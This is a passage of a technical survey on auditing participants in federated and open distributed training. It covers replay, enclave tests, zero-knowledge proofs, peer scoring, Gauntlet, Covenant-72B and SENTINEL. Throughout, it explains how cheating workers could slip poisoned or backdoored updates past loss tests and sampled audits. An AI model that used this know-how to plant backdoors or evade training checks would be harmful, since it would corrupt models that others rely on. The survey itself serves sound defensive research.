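For a model with 26 million parameters, the audit takes the server 32 milliseconds per round, about 4% of the time an honest round takes. Each client sends 4.35 kilobytes. The server keeps these figures low by comparing only 256 randomly chosen blocks out of about 100,000, but with a sample this small, the 5% limit on differing blocks is too tight. An honest client that differs in 3.2% of all its blocks would exceed the limit in about 7% of rounds. Raising the limit to 10% would make these false alarms very rare, and the limit would still be far below the share of blocks that differ in the attacks.

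More seriously, the fingerprint proves only that the client has the right model somewhere. When Kuehne-Schlinkert gave the attackers a second, untouched copy of the model to answer from, the server caught none of them. The audit also doesn't examine the client's update. After answering the challenge, a free-rider can send a made-up update and a saboteur can train on poisoned data. The detection rate d is therefore close to zero for the attacks that lazy verification is meant to stop.

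### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the server that a calculation on private data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing and an honest proof always passes, so d is almost 1 and the false rejection rate r is 0 for whatever the proof covers. But many proofs for federated learning don't cover the training.

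In *FedPoP* (2025), a client proves that it participated in training with secure aggregation. The proof takes 0.06 seconds, but it doesn't show that the client's update was good.

Participants can prove how well a model scores on private data without revealing the data. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), clients prove that the shared model's loss on their own data is below a threshold. On a standard set of handwritten digits, each client takes about half a second to produce its proof, and the server takes about 0.3 seconds to verify it. *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) requires every participant to prove the loss of its newly trained model on a private test batch. For an image model with 1.3 million parameters, proving the loss on ten examples took 76 seconds on a data-centre GPU and 11 minutes without a GPU. The proof was 118 kilobytes and took 0.1 seconds to verify.

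Taherpour and Wang describe their system as admitting only correctly trained updates, but the proof covers only how well the model performs, not how the participant trained it. A backdoored model could pass because it performs well on ordinary examples and participants choose their own test batches. In the experiments, accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 99% to 88% as the share of malicious participants rose from 5% to 30%. Those attackers added noise to their updates, which raises the loss, so a backdoor designed to leave the loss unchanged would be a harder test.

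**Scoring well on the auditor's data.** In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor picks the test texts, then proves the model's loss on those texts. Committing first prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test or computing the loss with different weights. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took under half a second. These times don't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover training.

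In ordinary federated learning, the server has each client's model and can test it without a proof. A proof is more useful with secure aggregation, where the server never sees the individual models. The client would then also have to prove that the committed model is the one it added to the sum.

To prove that it ran a training step correctly, the client has to cover the backward pass and the weight update as well as the forward pass. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an old image model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a faster one that takes tens of seconds for a network with 10 million parameters. A federated update usually combines many training steps, and each needs its own proof.

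Even a valid proof of training leaves the data unchecked unless it ties the batch to an approved source. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs that include the origin of the data. Like the signatures in the enclave scheme, these proofs are only as reliable as the party that approved the records.

### Proofs from everyone or from a sample?

Taherpour and Wang require a proof from every participant in every round. To avoid delays, participants submit their updates first and compute the proofs in the background, with a grace period of two rounds. But rounds in the image experiment took about 8 seconds, and each proof takes 76 seconds. A participant with one GPU would therefore fall further behind every round, and the model would incorporate many updates before their proofs arrived.

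Asking for only one proof in ten would solve the backlog. Each client would commit to its data and results in every round. The server would then randomly choose which clients must prove their work, and count a missing proof as a failed audit. This is lazy verification with a different kind of audit, so the usual formulas apply. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* allows for this by making proofs of individual steps optional in federated training, where clients have limited upload bandwidth.

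The owner does the extra computation when it audits sampled updates by replay, but the client does nearly all of it when the audit uses zero-knowledge proofs. The owner would then presumably have to pay clients more or lose those with weak hardware.

### Clients that audit each other

Clients can also test one another's updates on their own private data. In *PASS* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the server sends every client the others' updates from the previous round. Each client measures how these change the model's accuracy on its own examples and reports the results. The server averages the reports and removes clients whose contribution is below a threshold. To protect privacy, clients add noise to their updates and delete 90% of the values before sending the rest.

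The experiments used small image models, ten honest clients, and one to 20 free-riders. At the strictest threshold, the server removed every free-rider but also 75% of the honest clients. At the most lenient, it removed 55% of the free-riders and 16% of the honest clients. With the settings Wang and colleagues chose, it removed all the free-riders and about 20% of the honest clients. In the run with five free-riders, three of the eight clients it removed were honest.

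An honest client is most at risk of being wrongly flagged when its data differ from the other clients'. If nine hospitals scan adults and one scans children, the children's hospital may submit an update that improves the model for its own patients and worsens it for the other nine. Its average score would be low every time, so repeating the audit wouldn't help. The selfish free-riders in the experiments were easier to detect, because they had trained on handwritten digits while the honest clients trained on photographs.

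The scheme also doesn't verify the reported scores, so malicious clients could give each other high scores and honest clients low ones. With 30 clients, each has to download 29 extra updates per round, which after the deletions are about the size of three full updates. The scheme is also incompatible with secure aggregation, because every client sees the others' updates.

### A cheap audit first, then an intrusive one

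*TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-stage audit to protect honest clients from mistaken removal. The server first runs a quick test on some clients' models each round and updates the probability that each client is malicious. Suppose 10% of clients are malicious, and the test correctly classifies 90% of malicious clients and 90% of honest ones (d = 0.9, r = 0.1). The probability that a client is malicious is then 50% after one failed test, 90% after two and almost 99% after three.

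When the probability passes a threshold, the server pauses training and fully audits the suspected clients, which must upload their training records and reproduce the training. This restores something close to replay, but only for a few clients.

*TrustFed* gives the accuracy after k audits as 1 minus the error rate to the power k, or 99.9% for three audits with a 10% error rate. That is the chance that at least one of the three verdicts is right, but the server can't identify which one. A majority vote would be right 97.2% of the time. Both figures require the audits' errors to be independent, and for the children's hospital they aren't. It might fail every quick test and reach the full audit with an apparent 99% probability of guilt.

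The full audit could clear the hospital, but the hospital would lose some of its privacy. *TrustFed* describes an earlier version of the method that required clients to upload their original training data. An owner could instead ask suspected clients to repeat the work inside an enclave or to produce a zero-knowledge proof. Proofs that are far too slow for every update might be practical for a handful of suspects.

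### What a given audit rate buys

Keeping the training data private affects both the detection rate d and the cost ratio c. The table assumes that the owner audits a tenth of the updates (v = 0.1), that errors are independent, and that the attack consists of ten updates. The third column covers a client that invents its updates, and the last column covers one that trains as agreed but on poisoned data from a source the owner has accepted.

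| Audit | Cost ratio c | Ten invented updates all escape | Ten poisoned updates all escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, if the owner has the data | 1 | 35% | 35% |
| Tests in an enclave | under 0.01, plus commitments for every update | 35% | 100% |
| Challenge gradient | about 0.04 | 100% | 100% |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | in the thousands | 35% | 100% |

The 35% figures assume d = 1, which is realistic for a client that invents an entire update. d would be much lower for an enclave that makes only a few tests per stage against a client that alters a few values. Peer scoring isn't in the table because its results are for whole training runs, not single audits.

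The last column shows the main loss. For a client that trains faithfully on poisoned records, d is zero, so even auditing every update would not help. The owner instead has to check where the records come from or limit how far each update can move the model.

The cost ratio c determines whether auditing only a sample makes sense. Enclave tests and challenge gradients add so little overhead per audit that the owner may as well use them on every update. Proofs of training add far more. If a step takes a tenth of a second and its proof takes 15 minutes, c is 9,000. Keeping the overhead v × c at 10% would mean proving one update in 90,000, and the chance of catching an attack of ten invented updates would be about 0.01%. If a proof took 30 seconds, c would be 300, and the same overhead would allow proving one update in 3,000, which would catch the attack about 0.3% of the time.

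## How have real training runs used partial audits?

The published evidence comes from controlled experiments and open runs. Researchers plant the attackers in a controlled experiment, so they can count how many the audits catch. Nobody knows how many participants cheat in an open run, where strangers take part for money. The two open runs described below tested whether an update improved the model instead of replaying the update, and this type of audit misses different kinds of cheating.

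### Workers who recompute each other's gradients

In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) ran controlled experiments in which workers audited each other. The models were small even for 2022, so the results are of historical interest, but the protocol combines random audits, bans and a limit on each update's influence.

Every worker holds a copy of the model, computes a gradient on public data and publishes a fingerprint of that gradient. The workers then average their gradients without a central server. After each step, they jointly generate a random number that picks a few validators and assigns each one a worker to check. Every worker has therefore committed to its gradient before the draw. Each validator recomputes its assigned worker's gradient instead of producing one of its own. If it reports a mismatch, all the others recompute the gradient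 too. They ban the worker if the gradient was false, or the validator if the gradient was correct.

Clipping limits the damage a worker can do before it is banned. If a gradient is further than a set distance from the centre of the group, it is treated as if it were at that distance. Each worker averages one slice of the gradient, and the others check the averaging with a random test similar to the one Freivalds devised for matrix products.

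In the main experiment, 16 workers, seven of them malicious, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. Some reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 1,000, others trained on wrong labels, and others coordinated small deviations within the normal spread. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from every attack except the coordinated small deviations, which required two. The workers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. Three rival methods that used robust aggregation and a trusted server failed against most of the attacks.

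With two validators among 16 workers, the audit rate v was 1/8. Malicious validators never accused anyone, so at first only nine in 16 audits could expose an attacker. The chance of catching a particular attacker therefore started at about 7% per step and rose as bans removed other attackers.

Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, with four validators per step. They tested two attacks, once each. The workers banned all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its original curve after about 150 steps. The simple formula, which assumes that every honest validator assigned to an attacker exposes it, gives an average of about 50 steps for the bans, which was too low here.

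The main overhead is the validators' computing time, which is an eighth of the total when two of 16 workers audit. In the ALBERT experiments, clipping added less than 3% to the length of a step, or 4% during an attack. With no attackers present, strong clipping lowered the classifier's final accuracy by 0.6%.

All these attacks were meant to ruin the model, not to plant a backdoor. If each malicious update has a 7% chance of being caught, one worker can submit four without being caught 75% of the time. About four poisoned batches were enough to plant Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. Averaging and clipping dilute each malicious gradient, so the attack would probably take more steps here, but the experiments can't show how many.

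An open network would still have the problem that fingerprints must match exactly, which is easier when every machine has the same type of GPU, as in the ALBERT experiments. Workers with mixed hardware would need reproducible software or a tolerance for small numerical differences. The verifier's dilemma also applies, because a validator can approve a gradient without recomputing it.

Gorbunov and colleagues propose a trial period to deal with banned workers who return under new names. Existing workers would audit a newcomer's gradients but leave them out of the average until enough randomly chosen validators had approved them, so the newcomer's work during the trial wouldn't contribute to the model. An attacker who splits one GPU evenly between two names has to fake half of each name's gradients, so each name has only a 0.1% chance of passing ten audits. The trial must also last long enough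 for the model to recover from the previous attack. A tenth of the run was more than three times as long as the longest recovery when seven of the 16 workers were attackers, and a hundredth of the run was enough when three were.

### Gauntlet: paying for a lower loss

Gauntlet is an audit and payment system for training runs that anyone can join without approval. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, 2025). Bittensor, a blockchain network, paid the workers in tokens.

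The auditors are validators, who put down a deposit of their own. In each round they choose five workers at random and calculate a score for each:

loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here Δ is the worker's update, β is a small step size, and L is the loss on a random sample of the training data. A positive score means the update improves the model. The scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a worker who does the same thing every time. The validators therefore rank the five against each other and keep a running rating for every worker, as online games do for their players.

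Updates are public, so a worker could score well by copying someone else's. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each worker its own data in every round. An honest update should lower the loss more on that data than on other data. If a worker's updates show no such difference over time, its score and pay drop towards zero.

A larger group of workers, always including the current top 15, goes through quick checks. Each worker's update must arrive on time and in the right format, and the worker's copy of the model must be within about three steps of the validator's. Each failure multiplies the worker's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its earlier value. Only the updates of the 15 highest-scoring workers enter the model. Pay depends on the square of the score, to encourage someone with ten GPUs to run one strong worker instead of ten weak ones.

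None of these tests shows whether a worker followed the recipe. Lidin and colleagues intend this because they want workers to find better recipes, for example by training on more data than the minimum. The approach also avoids rounding differences between GPUs, and the loss test needs no backward pass.

A loss test can miss a malicious update because the update can still lower the loss. A worker could train on its assigned data and add a few poisoned examples. The update should still improve the model on ordinary text, so it would probably pass, and the network would pay the attacker for it. The backdoored classifier of Seddik and colleagues also kept its ordinary accuracy, so the detection rate d of a loss test could be close to zero for a backdoor, and auditing more workers would not raise it. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss malicious behaviour.

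Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge that a worker can do damage with one bad update before its score falls. With five loss tests per round and 15 updates entering the model, at most a third of those updates are tested that round. The others are included because of their workers' earlier scores. To limit the harm, Gauntlet scales the updates to the same size before averaging them, then uses only the sign of the result for each weight. Lidin and colleagues report that the scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious workers, but they give no figures.

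On three standard benchmarks, the finished model scored within half a percentage point of one Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally for the same number of steps. In separate simulations, which didn't include a saboteur, a worker who processed twice as much data received a higher rating and one who was three steps behind received a lower rating. For the open run, they don't report how many people took part, how many updates failed the tests or how much computing the validators used.

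### Covenant-72B: the same tests on a larger model

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times as large, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Anyone could take part in principle, but each worker was expected to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre GPUs. Each worker trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then uploaded one compressed update. Exchanging the updates took another 70 seconds.

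The validator ran quick checks on every worker and loss tests on a subset, and it carried ratings over from round to round. A worker got a negative score if its update lowered the loss more on random data than on its assigned data. Before averaging, the system scaled the updates relative to their median size so that no single worker could dominate.

On average, 24.4 workers submitted an update in each round, and 16.9 of those updates entered the model. At least 70 different workers contributed over the whole run. The system accepted at most 20 updates per round and deliberately kept a few workers in reserve, and some of the rejected updates were merely of low quality, so the difference of 7.5 updates per round doesn't measure the amount of cheating. Lidin and colleagues mention suspected copying as one reason for rejection, but don't say how often they suspected it or whether they confirmed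 any case.

The model's scores are good evidence that open participation didn't ruin the training, though they don't show whether anyone planted a backdoor. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B.

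Replay would have been possible but expensive at this scale. Replaying a tenth of the accepted updates means recomputing about 1.7 of them per round, which would occupy roughly two more machines with eight B200s each. The workers would also have had to follow one fixed recipe and record their random seeds, and the validators would have needed a tolerance that still worked after 30 steps of drift.

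Gauntlet also concentrates power in the auditor. In the 2025 version, the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of top workers and the saved copies of the model. Control of the wider network became a public dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI, which trained the model, left Bittensor. According to *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, by the German news site BTC-ECHO, the company accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than the network's public image suggested, and complained of suspended token payouts. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation of these claims. The dispute shows that workers also have to trust whoever controls their pay, which is a separate problem from cheating by workers.

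### SENTINEL: monitoring all the traffic

When each worker holds only a few layers, no worker produces a complete update for a validator to test. Dolatabadi and colleagues built SENTINEL to monitor everything that passes between pipeline stages instead. They reject random sampling because some attacks can damage training within a few steps, before a sample is likely to include them. This objection is fair for crude sabotage, although an owner who notices the damage can return to a saved state.

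The owner places trusted verifiers between the stages. For each stage, a verifier keeps running averages of the intermediate results that go forward through the model and the gradients that come back. It compares every new submission with these averages on four measures, including the average size of the difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. The alarm threshold adjusts automatically to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

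A worker is banned after five violations, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. A deviation 100 times the threshold leads to an immediate ban. One worker's false output can make every later stage look wrong, so the verifiers warn each other to avoid blaming the workers at those stages. They also replace the affected values with stored averages so that training can continue.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this in controlled experiments of 5,000 steps. In the tests below, between a quarter and three-eighths of the workers at each stage were malicious, except in the 4-billion-parameter test, where the share followed that test's ablation settings.

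The table gives the share of attackers that SENTINEL banned, the share of banned workers that were malicious, and the final loss, with the loss of an undisturbed run in brackets.

| Test | Attackers banned | Bans that were correct | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False intermediate results, 12 attacks, 0.6 billion parameters | 92–100% | 85–100% | 3.81–3.84 (3.82) |
| Gradients with reversed or randomly flipped signs, 4 attacks, same model | 0% | no bans | 3.89–3.99 (3.82) |
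| Mixed attacks, three datasets, same model | 87–92% | 82–92% | 3.78–3.83 (3.78–3.84) |
| Mixed false intermediate results, 4 billion parameters, 176 workers | 69% | 95% | 3.71 (3.67) |

The attacks that SENTINEL missed did less damage than most of those it caught, but they still did some, as the second row shows. False alarms were worst in a test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, where attackers sent results that were 100 steps old. SENTINEL caught every attacker, but five of every eight workers it banned were honest.

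In the notation used here, v is 1 and d depends entirely on the attack, so repeated audits don't help against sign flips.

The monitoring itself costs far less than full duplication. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the rent of a verifier at about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. In one test they used 32 verifiers for 128 workers, which would add about 3% to the rental bill at these prices. The extra cost may be lower, because the training framework they used already needs such machines to route data between stages.

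The owner also has to provide honest workers. Each standard experiment began with 1,000 warm-up steps without attacks, and trusted workers must run the first and last layers. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest keeping at least one trusted worker at every stage for the whole run. In their example, the owner controls 40 of 320 workers.

SENTINEL doesn't cover cheating when several copies of the same stage average their gradients, which the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues does check. It also doesn't cover backdoors, although Ersoy and colleagues planted theirs from a single intermediate stage, the position that SENTINEL monitors. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that undetected deviations can move the finished model away from a good solution only by an amount proportional to the threshold, but this guarantee concerns only the training loss.

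### Psyche, IOTA and Verde

Other open training projects have published rules that come closer to replay. One is Psyche, the training network of the AI company Nous Research. LambdaClass, Nous Research's engineering partner, writes in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that some workers act as witnesses and use Bloom filters to verify the results they receive. A Bloom filter is a compact record that shows whether an item is probably in a set, so it can help confirm that a result arrived but not that the worker computed it correctly. To check correctness, selected workers "should recompute" another worker's training and compare the gradients. LambdaClass says rounding differences make this difficult.

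This design is lazy verification by replay, but Psyche's best-known run is weak evidence of how well it works with unvetted participants. Lidin and colleagues say that run, which trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience, was limited to approved participants. Screening people before they join directly lowers the malicious selection probability p, and may have protected the model more than any audit did.

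Macrocosmos, a company that also builds on a blockchain, describes its rules in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025). Each worker trains a few layers, as in SENTINEL's setting. To divide the pay, the system estimates how the loss changes when different workers process the same stage of the model. This method is based on the Shapley value, a standard way to share a reward according to what each member adds to a group. Like Gauntlet, it measures usefulness rather than faithful computation, so it can also miss backdoors. The primer leaves the full design and the supporting experiments to later publications.

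Gensyn, the company behind the reproducible training run of Donaghy and colleagues, also developed *Verde*, which resolves disagreements between a trainer and a verifier. The two find the earliest training step where their results differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ. Referees recompute only that operation. *Verde* thus extends the search that Srivastava and colleagues used for saved states down to a single calculation, such as one matrix product.

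As with that search, someone has to recompute the work before a dispute can arise. Gensyn guarantees a correct result if at least one verifier is honest. If the owner audits only a sample, the guarantee can cover only the steps that an honest verifier recomputes, so the owner still has to choose an audit rate.

### What the four main systems report

Neither open run provides enough information to calculate d or r, because nobody knows which workers were malicious. The controlled experiments measure detection, but only for attacks that the researchers chose.

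| | Gorbunov and colleagues | Gauntlet, 1.2 billion parameters | Covenant-72B | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Controlled | Open | Open | Controlled |
| Who audits | Randomly chosen workers | Validators with deposits | Gauntlet validator | Trusted verifiers |
| Share examined | 1 or 2 of 16 workers per step; 4 of 64 | Loss test on 5 workers per round; quick checks on more | Loss test on a subset; quick checks on all | All traffic between stages |
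| What the test measures | Whether the gradient matches a recomputed one | Whether the update lowers the loss | Whether the update lowers the loss | Whether results look unusual |
| After a failure | Ban | Lower score, less pay, loss of place in the top 15 | Lower score, possible exclusion from the round | Ban after five violations, or at once if extreme |
| Attacks reported | All attackers banned, usually within 150 steps | Effect of bad workers "significantly reduced", no count | Suspected copying, no count | 0–100% of attackers banned, depending on the attack |
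| Overhead reported | 1/16 to 1/8 of computing power, plus under 4% of step time | None given | 70 seconds of communication per round; no figure for audits | About $0.15 an hour per verifier |
| Not disclosed or not tested | Backdoors, mixed hardware | Number of workers, failed audits, validators' computing cost | Number of loss tests per round, confirmed cheating, validators' computing cost | Backdoors, cheating during gradient averaging |
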